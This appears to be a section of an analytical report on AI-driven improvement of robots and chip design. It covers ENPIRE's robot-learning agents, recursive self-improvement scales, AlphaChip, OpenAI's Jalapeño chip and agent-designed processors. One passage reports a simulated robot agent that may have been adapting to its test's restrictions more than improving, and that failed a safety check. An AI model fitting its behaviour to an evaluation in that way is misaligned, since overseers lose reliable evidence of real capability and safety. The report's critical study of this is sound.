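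Developers can do a lot about this without a new chip. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the model to 3.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. A smaller model trained to imitate a large one saves more. A model can also produce several actions each time its weights are read. If it produces ten, a robot that takes thirty actions a second needs only three readings a second, or 21 GB/s for the original model. Four-bit weights halve this to 10.5 GB/s, a twentieth of the original requirement.

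When a robot's software sends ten actions together, the last one is based on a camera image about a third of a second old. This delay hardly matters when the robot is folding a towel, but it's too long for catching a glass that has started to slip. A simple, fast controller can partly make up for this delay. In ENPIRE, the learned policy, the program that turns sensor readings into movements, set targets 30 times a second, and separate controllers adjusted the joints 100 times a second to follow them.

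Software can still improve on current robot chips, but the chips' bandwidth forces a choice between a larger model and quicker reactions. A developer who makes the model more efficient can use the freed bandwidth to run a more capable one, until bandwidth is again the limit.

### How long real trials take

A robot running 30-second trials nonstop completes 2,880 a day. A million trials would take about 347 days on one robot and 3.5 days on a hundred. Both figures are optimistic, because they leave no time for putting the objects back, charging or repairs. Someone also has to supply the hundred robots, unless other robots assemble them. But the extra robots don't need to be any better than the first, so more hardware of the same kind is enough to ease this limit.

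The number of trials researchers need depends on how small an improvement they want to detect. The usual statistical standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. By that standard, detecting an improvement from a 50% success rate to 70% takes about 90 trials each of the old and new policies, which one robot can run in an hour and a half. Detecting an improvement from 90% to 92% takes about 3,200 trials of each, or more than two days. Each round of improvement therefore tends to take longer to check as the robot gets better, which in the growth model would count as ideas getting harder to find.

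*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, gives further reasons why real trials are difficult. A robot's sensors are noisy and capture only part of what happened, so it may not be able to tell why it failed. The same action can lead to different results. Resetting a scene takes time, and some mistakes, such as injuring people nearby, can't be undone.

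The usual reply is to practise in simulation. Xiao and colleagues mention Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the scoring rules for training a simulated robot. It runs thousands of simulated trials a minute. At 2,000 a minute, a million trials would take just over eight hours. How much this helps depends on whether a policy that works in the simulator also works on a real robot. Simulators only approximate the contact between objects that makes up most manual work.

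Simulation can still be useful if it only ranks the candidates. An article by the Chinese outlet DoNews, *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司* (2026), describes a test of a world model, a simulator that a neural network has learned from data. The researchers ran 600 pairs of simulated and real trials, covering six tasks and five versions of a policy. The world model preserved 89% of the real ranking of the policies. A developer could use such a model to discard weak candidates and test only the rest on real robots. If it discarded nine in ten, real testing would shrink to a tenth, but the best candidate would sometimes be lost.

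Video of people at work is another way to save robot time. It is far more plentiful than robot recordings, and it can teach a model the order of steps in a job and how objects usually move. However, it doesn't record how hard a hand pressed, and a human hand moves differently from a two-fingered gripper. A robot that has learned from video still has to use its own body to learn how hard to press and how to move its gripper.

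### The ENPIRE experiment

Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA and two American universities built a system to find out whether AI agents could do the research normally needed to teach a robot a new skill. The system has four modules. The environment module resets the scene after each trial and checks whether the trial succeeded. The policy improvement module changes and retrains the control program. The rollout module runs the program on one or more real robots. In the evolution module, AI agents that write code study the logs, read research papers and revise the training method.

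The experiment used eight identical stations. Each had two six-joint arms with a simple gripper, several cameras, and a workstation with one RTX 5090 card. Each station had its own coding agent, and the agents shared their code through an ordinary version-control system. An agent could copy a promising method from another station or merge it with its own.

The robots had four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. For each task, people first had to record a few minutes of successes and failures, specify how accurate and how fast the automatic judge had to be, and give feedback while the agents built the reset and scoring routines. After that, the agents worked without human help.

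The agents produced policies with a 99% success rate on tasks such as block pushing, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. On pin insertion, they reached that rate faster than an earlier leading method that relied on human corrections. But a trial counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries, so a robot that succeeded less than half the time on each attempt could reach 99% if the attempts were independent. Xiao and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a robot sees its previous failure and should be able to recover from it. That is reasonable to want from a working robot, but a factory that needs a part in place within two seconds would care more about the first attempt.

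The agents' target for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. A policy with a true success rate of 95% would pass this test about 8% of the time, and a policy with a 99% rate would pass about 60% of the time. The trials also began at the hardest part of the task, with the robot already holding the pin above the hole. The results are good evidence that the agents solved these narrow problems, but much weaker evidence of how well the robots would perform in an unfamiliar workshop.

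ENPIRE also directly compares simulation with reality. Three commercial coding agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, tried to solve the block-pushing task by writing control rules. All three succeeded in simulation, two reaching 95% within about two hours. Two of the three failed on the real robots, where friction and the block's movement varied between trials and between robots in ways the agents had not encountered in simulation.

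Adding robots and agents together shortened the research. Going from one robot and one agent to eight of each cut the time to solve the block-pushing task from about five hours to about two, and pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times the resources made the work only about two and a half times as fast, and the robot time used for block pushing rose from about 5 robot-hours to 16.

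Part of the reason is that the robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code, fixed errors or waited for the language model to answer. As the fleet grew, each robot spent a smaller share of its time on experiments because the agents spent more time summarising one another's work. The agents' use of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, also rose faster than the number of robots. At least at this scale, then, the robots were not the only bottleneck, and faster agents could have run more trials on the same eight stations.

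A few ideas accounted for most of the progress on pin insertion. Keeping the learning policy close to example movements raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while later adjustments added about one point each. Gains would shrink like this if the easy improvements came first, but also because a success rate already close to 100% can't rise much further.

The agents changed only the software for each task. The arms, grippers, cameras and computers stayed the same, as did the language models that did the research. The same arms went from failing a task to doing it reliably, so the hardware had a lot of unused capability, which counts in favour of the software-only view. But people chose tasks that the arms could physically do. Clark also points out that such a system can take on only tasks that it can score and reset automatically. Sorting pins meets that condition, but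 cooking a meal mostly doesn't, because the ingredients can't be uncooked.

### Other robots that learn from their own trials

Other work in 2026 took a similar approach. DoNews describes Q-Planning, a method that leaves a robot's trained policy unchanged and adds a second program, which learns from past successes and failures to predict which of the proposed actions will work. Over five rounds, success on two real-world tasks for a two-armed robot rose from 40% to 90% and from 25% to 80% without new human demonstrations, though people still reset the scene and judged each trial. The method can't choose an action that the original policy never proposes, which limits how much it can improve even within software. ASPIRE, a system from NVIDIA, diagnoses a robot's failures, tests repairs to its control program and saves the ones that work in a library of skills for later tasks.

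Unitree plans a broader system, according to DoNews, in which a large AI model would search for research, write control code, try it in simulation and on real robots, and use the scores in its next attempt. Wang said Unitree's staff would also take part. He expected the system to make robot development much more efficient, but Yicai (第一财经) reported no results from it.

A robot's self-improvement is recursive only if the robot also improves its method of improvement. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that learns to grasp. If it trains on its failed attempts and gets better at grasping, it has improved itself. If it also notices that it has too few examples of objects slipping, changes how it collects data and keeps that change for later training, it has revised its method of improvement. To show that the revision was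 worthwhile, researchers would have to test both methods on the same starting robot, with the same resources, and find that the revised one led to larger gains.

Duan and colleagues set out a scale for such claims in *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), a paper by 35 Chinese researchers. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels:

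| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after people have put it to use |
| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement itself |

Duan and colleagues classified 491 papers and placed 75.4% of them at the first two levels and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. The levels describe what the AI controls, so a Level 5 system need not improve quickly or for long. DoNews reports that Duan's team put most of the leading work on robots at Levels 2 and 3, with Level 4 found mainly in simulation. They consider software the easiest place to start because a program can test a code change at once, while robots give slower and more expensive feedback. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a 2026 paper on reusable robot skills, places its own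 system within the first three levels.

Zhou and colleagues' stricter scale for robots runs from L0 to L5. At L3, a robot improves its performance across several tasks, and at L4 it also changes how it improves. L5 requires an independent evaluator to confirm that each new method leads to larger gains than the last. They found no published work that met their definition of physical recursive self-improvement. Another survey, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), likewise found that most systems improve themselves but few revise how they do so.

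In November, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tested one simulated robot against the same scale. The agent could change only the text that its language model read. It reached L3 and adopted one change to its own method of improvement, but repeated runs did not clearly show that the change helped. At L5 it failed a preset safety test because the robot touched the table in two trials with the revised instructions and in none with the original method's instructions. The experiment limited the number of requests, so much of what the agent learned was how to manage with fewer. An agent in this position may be adapting to the restrictions of its test as much as getting better at the work.

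Zhou and colleagues define each generation of a robot by its trained models, the software around them, the method of improvement and the stored experience. The definition doesn't include motors, batteries or chips, so a robot could reach L5 with the hardware it started with.

### Designing the body and the controller together

A better body can make a robot easier to control as well as stronger. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018), David Ha let a learning algorithm adjust the legs of a simulated four-legged robot while it learned to walk. Its score rose from about 3,400 with the original body to about 5,800 with the new one. A developer who had changed only the controller would have missed that gain. But lengthening a simulated leg requires no new parts, and the leg never breaks, so we can't tell from these scores how much a real robot would gain.

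In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews and colleagues built a computer-designed robot. Their program started with a random body without legs and repeatedly changed its shape in simulation to make it walk. After 26 seconds on an ordinary computer, it had produced a legged design that moved about half a body length per second. They then printed a mould, cast the body in silicone rubber and pumped air in and out to move it, and the real robot walked too. It was small, had no on-board computer or battery, and was far simpler than a humanoid. Even so, the rubber alone took a couple of hours to set, several hundred times as long as the design had taken.

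## How AI models improve parts of a chip design

As with the silicone robot, designers can improve a chip many times on a computer before anyone makes it. The design is a set of files, and programs can check and score most of them without a factory. By late 2026, AI models had improved circuits in commercial chips this way, although people still ran the projects.

### From specification to tape-out

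Engineers design a chip in stages, starting with a list of requirements and ending with a drawing of billions of transistors. At each stage they add detail, then check that the new version still does what the previous one did.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The programs the chip must run, and a budget | Required functions, speed, power and cost | Review by people |
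| Architecture | Specification | Plan of computing units, memories and connections | Simulated runs of real programs |
| RTL | Architecture plan | Code for what the circuits do at each clock step | Automatic code checks, small tests |
| Verification | RTL and specification | Bugs to fix, then evidence that the RTL is correct | Measures of how much behaviour the tests covered |
| Synthesis | RTL and a library of gates | Network of logic gates | Proof that gates and RTL agree; estimates of speed, power and area |
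| Placement and wiring | Network of gates | Position of every gate and wire | Calculated delays and crowding |
| Final checks | Complete layout | Corrected layout | Timing and power analysis, the factory's drawing rules |
| Tape-out | Approved layout | Files for the factory | Tests on the finished chips |

People mostly write the specification, because it depends on what a company wants to run or sell. A language model can check it for gaps and contradictions, but no program can measure whether the company has asked for the right chip.

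Architects then decide how many multipliers the chip will have, how much memory to put beside them and how data will travel between the two. AI can propose plans and try them in a simulator, which estimates how long real programs would take to run on each one. The estimates are rough because the circuits don't exist yet.

RTL stands for register-transfer level. A register stores a number between ticks of the chip's clock. RTL code describes what happens to those numbers at each tick, for instance "add these two values and keep the sum". Engineers usually write it in a language such as SystemVerilog. Because RTL is text with a strict grammar, language models can write and revise it much as they do software.

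In verification, engineers simulate the RTL and compare its output with that of a trusted reference program. Millions of tests can miss a bug that appears only when a rare instruction runs while a memory queue is full. AI models can write extra tests, read the logs of failed ones and propose repairs. Mistakes are more serious here than in software, because an update can't change the wiring of a finished chip.

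Next, a synthesis program translates the RTL into logic gates, chosen from a library of small predesigned circuits called standard cells. Conventional algorithms have done this for decades, but AI can tune the program's many settings. Since 2020, Synopsys, a major maker of chip design software, has sold a product that does this tuning.

Placement programs find a position for every cell and memory block, and routing programs draw the wires between them. Long wires delay signals and use power, and wires in crowded areas may not fit. AI has mainly helped by proposing positions for the large blocks.

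In the final checks, programs test the layout at different temperatures and voltages, compare it with the network of gates, and look for wires that are too thin or too close together for the factory to make. AI can suggest repairs, but the repaired layout has to pass the same checks. At tape-out, the company sends the files to the factory, and AI can no longer improve that version of the chip. In practice, the stages overlap. For example, engineers often go back and change the RTL if a signal arrives too late after placement.

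### Why circuits suit automated search

An AI agent that changes a circuit has to test whether the new version still gives the right results and whether it is better than the old one. These tests need no physical parts, and the agent can run as many at once as its computers and software licences allow. A robot, by contrast, needs its arms, the objects it handles and perhaps half a minute for every trial.

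Engineers can check a small circuit by testing every possible input. An 8-bit multiplier has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, which a computer can test in a moment. But a 32-bit multiplier has about 18 billion billion, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion pairs a second. For larger circuits, engineers therefore use equivalence checkers, programs that try to prove mathematically that the old and new versions always produce the same output.

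Synthesis then gives estimates of power, performance and area (PPA). Performance depends on the slowest path, since a signal has to get from one register to the next within a single tick. On a chip that runs at 1.7 gigahertz, a tick lasts about 0.59 nanoseconds. If one path needs 0.65 nanoseconds, either the whole chip must run slower or someone must shorten that path. An AI agent can read these estimates after each attempt and use them to decide what to try next.

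Synthesis programs already optimise circuits, but they mostly work on the logic between registers and leave the registers where the engineer put them. A language model can reorganise the calculation itself. It might drop digits that no later step uses, or have the circuit compute two possible answers at once and select the right one when a late signal arrives.

The scores have weaknesses too. A change that saves 5% of a circuit's area but makes it 3% slower is an improvement only if the designers care more about area. Estimates straight after synthesis also leave out much of the effect of the wires, so a circuit that looks smaller may be slower once a program has placed it. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, has warned against picturing hardware agents as software agents that write, compile and test code. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes him calling the work "a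 lot less straightforward".

### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve at Google

Google's AlphaChip was an early and much-disputed attempt to have AI do one of these stages. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. It places macros, large blocks such as memories, on a rectangular area. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 objects on a grid of 1,000 squares, too many to try one by one.

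AlphaChip placed one macro at a time. A neural network read the list of connections and chose a square for the next macro, and after the last one a conventional method filled in the standard cells around them. The system then received a score:

score = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density)

The weights a and b set the importance of crowded wires and crowded cells. The program estimated wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points and adding its width to its height. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so they count as 7. The network learned by reinforcement, gradually favouring choices that had led to good scores. Google first trained it on earlier chip blocks so that it would begin a new one with some experience. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours the network produced layouts as good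 as or better than those of human experts.

Other researchers questioned the comparisons. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. They found that a commercial tool often did better, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and accepts fewer of the bad ones over time.

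Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the critics had not run the same method. The critics had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and stopped before the network had finished learning. The researchers also objected that the test designs used much older manufacturing technology than Google's chips. These differences are serious, but Google trained AlphaChip on confidential blocks, so outsiders couldn't have repeated the original experiment exactly.

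Google says it has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its own AI chip, the TPU. This is good evidence that the layouts work, since a bad one would have cost Google a lot of money. But it doesn't show whether another method would have found equally good layouts with the same amount of computing, which is the point in dispute.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, worked on RTL instead. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised TPU circuit for matrix multiplication. TPU designers confirmed that the shorter version was correct, and Google put it into a forthcoming chip. The synthesis tools independently caught the same waste later, so the change may have saved little or nothing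 in the finished chip. Still, it showed that a language model could find a real improvement in a production circuit at an early stage.

### How long Jalapeño took

OpenAI reported much larger effects in 2026 from its first chip, Jalapeño. It is an inference chip, which runs models that have already been trained. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom, which helps other companies develop their own chips, contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

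In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credits Broadcom with the networking and the "silicon implementation", a term that usually covers the stages from synthesis to the final checks. Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

In *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* (2025), Reuters put OpenAI's own chip team at 40 people, at about the time detailed design began. That is small for a chip of this class, but the figure excludes Broadcom's engineers, and the team may have grown before tape-out.

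Most headlines about Jalapeño gave its development time as nine months. The figure is correct only for one part of the project:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL | Tape-out | About 9 months |
| First hiring for the team | Tape-out | About 16 months |
| Concept | First silicon | Under 20 months |

OpenAI's announcement counts the nine months from "initial design" to tape-out, and ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, reports from OpenAI's talk at the Hot Chips conference that the count starts at the first RTL. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts the 16 months from the middle of 2024, when it says the work began. The two figures are consistent, since together they would put the first RTL in early 2025 and tape-out that autumn, with the earlier months going to recruitment, specification and architecture.

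The announcement's summary line, which gives nine months "from design to production", is misleading because tape-out comes before production. As Futurum Group points out, after tape-out a company still has to test the silicon, raise the share of chips that work, build the systems around them and finish the software. OpenAI had only engineering samples in August 2026 and planned to begin using the chip in its data centres by the end of the year, nearly two years after the first RTL.

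OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) attributes the short development time partly to AI, which helped the team try out different designs and shortened each round of design, measurement and verification.

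How much time this saved is hard to say, since nobody designed the same chip without AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months without language models, according to *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit* (Sato, Young and Patterson, 2017). This shows that a capable team with a clear purpose can move quickly without such models, but the first TPU was far simpler than Jalapeño, so the comparison doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI.

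### How Jalapeño performed

A language model first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes an answer, which depends more on how quickly the chip can read the model's weights from memory. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip to move data as little as possible in both phases. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 computing sections, each paired with its own portion of the memory so that the delay in fetching data is predictable. The chip has 216 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, about 56 times that of the Jetson Thor robot computer. At its full rating of 700 watts, it would drain a humanoid robot's 2-kilowatt-hour battery in less than three hours, so it is strictly for data centres.

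OpenAI compared Jalapeño with two of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips on three publicly available models. It reported throughput, the total amount of text processed per second, for each kilowatt of the chips' rated power. Multiplying by the power ratings gives the throughput per chip:

| Model | NVIDIA chip | Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt, relative to NVIDIA's | Throughput per chip, relative to NVIDIA's | Time to complete a request, Jalapeño and NVIDIA |
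|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.1 times | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 0.8 times | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 0.8 times | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

Jalapeño answered faster and did more work per kilowatt in all three tests, but on the two larger models each Jalapeño chip did about a fifth less work than an NVIDIA chip. The NVIDIA chips are rated at 1,200 and 1,400 watts, roughly twice Jalapeño's rating. Work per kilowatt would matter most to a company short of electricity, while work per chip would matter more if chips were scarce, though the chips also differ in how much silicon they contain.

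OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the test runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip's answers to a set of mathematics questions were as accurate as those from NVIDIA chips. They did not run their full set of tests, and would have preferred a test with long conversations, which strain the memory and surrounding software more. They also think Jalapeño should be compared with NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, rather than Blackwell, because Rubin uses the same type of memory as Jalapeño and was already beginning to reach customers. Based on NVIDIA's claims, they estimate Rubin's performance per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the GB200. That figure comes from different tests, so it can't be compared directly with Jalapeño's 1.9, but it makes a lasting lead over NVIDIA doubtful.

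NVIDIA's chips had one advantage in the tests because they used multi-token prediction, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. According to ServeTheHome, this can reduce the number of large-model passes by a factor of up to eight. Jalapeño produced one token per pass, so it may have more speed to gain from better software.

AI has also improved the software that runs on the chip. Every new type of model needs kernels, the low-level programs that divide its arithmetic among a chip's units. OpenAI gave Jalapeño a regular, predictable structure partly so that AI could write these programs. With the help of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a GPT Astra model, the team got high performance from the three publicly available models within two months, though none of them was in the chip's original production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS,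 the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. The chip's design made these software improvements easier, and they took effect without a new chip.

Jalapeño's benefit to AI research is narrower than its benchmark results suggest. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't design the chip for training new models, so the company still depends heavily on NVIDIA and others. In the production function for research, inference chips mainly increase labour, because they can run more AI researchers. They add less to the computing available for experiments, many of which involve training. This division isn't strict, because some experiments consist largely of running models, and Jalapeño could also free other chips for training.

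### What OpenAI's models changed in the circuits

OpenAI described the changes to the circuits themselves in November, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026). According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), which covers that report in detail in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), OpenAI began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025. GPT-4o was an early model by the standards of late 2026, but it found savings that the conventional design process had missed.

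The models worked on a vector unit, which applies the same operation to a row of numbers at once, and a matrix unit, which multiplies whole tables of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. In the vector unit, the models revised the adders, the multipliers, the conversion between number formats and the pipeline, which divides a calculation into steps separated by registers. In the matrix unit, they redesigned the circuits that multiply pairs of low-precision numbers and add up the results.

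One new multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder saved a similar amount of area but still took two cycles. Finishing in one cycle delivers each result sooner and requires fewer registers to hold intermediate results. It doesn't double the number of multiplications a chip can do per second, because a two-cycle multiplier can usually start on a new pair of numbers every cycle while it finishes the previous pair.

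OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and about 10% in the matrix unit. It checked the changes during tests on the manufactured chip. Those tests can show that the circuits work, but the area savings remain estimates because no Jalapeño was manufactured without the changes for comparison. The percentages also exclude any memories and empty space for wires in the units.

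The work with AMD, a competitor of NVIDIA, is a better test in some ways, because a second company had to decide whether the changes were worth using. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. They used Synopsys tools to check that each block still did the same job and to assess trade-offs between power, performance and area (PPA). AMD's engineers had already optimised these designs heavily, but the changes still improved PPA by as much as 14%. AMD put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture and others into the design files for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU, or general-purpose processor.

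AMD's decision to include the change in a tape-out is more persuasive than a benchmark score, because the company risks losing money if the change is wrong. However, the 14% is the best result, and a typical block may have gained much less. PPA also combines power, performance and area, so it's unclear from the figure how much of the gain was in speed.

OpenAI said that the work took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. If so, progress on those blocks was at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. The pace may not last, because AI was working through these circuits for the first time and may have found the easiest savings first.

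OpenAI's next step is a model trained specifically for chip design. On 30 September, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop this model, called GPT-Synopsys. OpenAI wants it to use design software as a professional chip engineer would. The agreement also shows that AI still depends on an outside supplier for the tools that check and score designs. Without them, an agent could not reliably tell which of its changes were improvements.

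### Tests on RISC-V processors

OpenAI compared models on two small processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both are open-source 32-bit designs that follow RISC-V, a public standard for the instructions a processor can carry out. In one task, a model had to change the existing RTL to increase the processor's throughput. In the other, it had to write the RTL from only a written specification. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs in all.

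GPT-6.2 Astra did best at improving existing RTL, although the summary of OpenAI's report names the older GPT-6 Astra. With a budget of about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, which is one generation older.

PicoRV32 leaves a lot of room for such gains, though. Its designer wanted a small core and deliberately left out circuitry that would have made it faster, so an average instruction takes about four clock cycles. A model can make the core much faster by adding such circuitry. AMD's flagship GPU has no comparable room for improvement, which helps explain why the gains there were percentages rather than multiples.

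All five models in the test scored higher when they designed a core from the specification than when they improved an existing one. On a normalised scale, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. Designing from scratch is probably not the easier task, though. The new designs may have scored higher because they could leave out some of the original's features, such as performance counters and some additional instructions, along with the circuitry those features need. Both cores and many other RISC-V designs are also public, so the models had probably seen similar code in training.

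OpenAI acknowledged the problem of missing features and said that future tests should have stricter functional requirements, a limit on area, and timing checks after physical synthesis, which takes the positions of the gates into account. Until then, the scores are useful for ranking models but are a weaker measure of how good the processors would be as products. Other groups have gone further and had agents design almost entire chips, though most were much simpler than Jalapeño.

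### From a better block to a better processor

A block that works 14% faster makes the whole processor 14% faster only if the processor spends all its time waiting for that block. Let p be the share of running time that depends on the block and s the factor by which the block gets faster. The standard formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a fifth of the running time depends on the block (p = 0.2) and s is 1.14, the processor gets about 2.5% faster. Doubling its speed would take about 28 successive gains of that size, compared with five or six if each 14% gain applied to the whole processor. If part of the 14% is a saving in power or area, the direct effect on speed is even smaller.

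All the circuits on the same clock have to finish within one tick, so speeding up one circuit allows a faster clock only if it was the slowest.

Reducing the area of a chip's components is useful even when the speed stays the same. If the matrix units occupied 30% of a chip and the vector units 10%, shrinking them by 10% and 13% respectively would free 4.3% of the chip's area. A designer could make the chip smaller and get a few per cent more chips from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes them, or fill the space with more computing units. If each unit is 10% smaller, 11% more of them fit in the same area, which works as long as there is enough power for them and the memory can supply their data.

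Memory often limits how fast a chip can run an AI model. While the model is generating an answer, extra multipliers may sit idle until the next weights arrive from memory. The same is true of the computer inside a robot. Smaller arithmetic circuits would help such a computer mainly if its designers used the saved area and power for a faster connection to memory.

These small gains could still add up, since AI can work on many blocks at once and each new chip can keep the improvements of the last. But a round of improvement takes far longer in chips than in software. OpenAI began the detailed design of Jalapeño with GPT-4o and had reached GPT-6.2 Astra before the chip was in general use. It works on more than one generation at a time, and said in August that the second was deep in development and the third was taking shape. Overlapping projects let new chips arrive more often, but applying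 the lessons from one chip to a later design still takes as long.

Faster design alone would remove only part of that delay. Even if AI had eliminated the nine months between first RTL and tape-out, Jalapeño would still have taken up to 11 months to go from concept to first silicon. Some of that time was spent recruiting people and deciding what to build, which AI might also speed up, and the rest was spent on manufacturing.

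## Whole chips designed by AI agents

In 2026, several groups had AI agents turn a short written request into a complete processor design. This is harder than improving one of AMD's circuits, because the agents also have to organise the processor and write the tests to check whether it works.

A chip designed by AI agents can be simulated, loaded onto an FPGA or manufactured in silicon. A simulation calculates what every circuit would do, but runs far more slowly than the chip would. An FPGA is a chip that can be reprogrammed with the logic of a new design, and it runs real programs, though usually at a lower clock speed than a dedicated chip. Only manufactured silicon shows the design's actual speed, how much power it uses and how many copies work.

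| Design | What people supplied | What the agents produced | Most advanced form reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a small processor | A 219-word specification | RTL, tests and layout | Simulation and layout |
| VerTQ, a block for an AI chip | A one-page request, research papers and a software version | Architecture, RTL, tests and FPGA layout | Simulation and FPGA layout |
| Redwood, an AI chip for robots | A specification by two architects | RTL, tests, proofs and software | FPGA running AI models |
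| Frostbite, a general-purpose processor | 25 test programs | Instruction set, compiler, RTL, tests and layout | Simulation and layout |
| JARVIS's filter, a circuit board | A request in plain words | Requirements, design, board and measurements | Working board |

### Verkor's processors

Language models were already helping to design whole chips in 2023. Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University designed a chip called QTcore-C1 by exchanging messages with GPT-4, which wrote the code for the circuits. They then had the chip manufactured, according to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) described a program that worked out a RISC-V processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The program took less than five hours, compared with about 5,000 hours of human work for an equivalent design. The processor could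 run the Linux operating system, but on a standard benchmark it was only about as fast as an Intel chip from 1991.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how AI agents at the start-up Verkor built a processor, VerCore, from 219 words of instructions, without further conversation with a person. Verkor's engineers asked for a 32-bit RISC-V processor with a five-stage pipeline, a clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors. They also required processor instructions to take at most 1.5 clock cycles on average. The agents had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

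The agents wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by following example programs through the pipeline one clock cycle at a time. They then wrote and tested each module, joined the modules, and ran the same programs on the simulated processor and on Spike. One comparison exposed a bug in how the processor handled jumps. A pipelined processor fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one, so when a program jumps, the processor has to discard what it has already fetched. VerCore executed it instead. An agent noticed that the third value the processor stored was wrong and traced the error through the recorded signals to the faulty logic.

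Once the programs ran correctly, the agents used timing reports from the layout to shorten the slowest paths. After 12 hours, the design reached 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the target. Krishna and colleagues compare the design's CoreMark score with that of a 2011 Intel Celeron.

The specification was short but had to be precise. *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, a commentary on the project, quotes Verkor's finding that without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agents sometimes produced a much slower processor. With the limit, the agents added a cycle counter to their tests and checked that the processor met it.

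VerCore existed only in simulation, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Its layout follows ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, so no factory could make the chip from that layout.

Other people can do similar work without Verkor's system. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu reports reaching 1.55 gigahertz on a comparable processor with one workstation and a consumer AI subscription. But the models had probably seen similar designs in training, as in OpenAI's RISC-V tests. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious.

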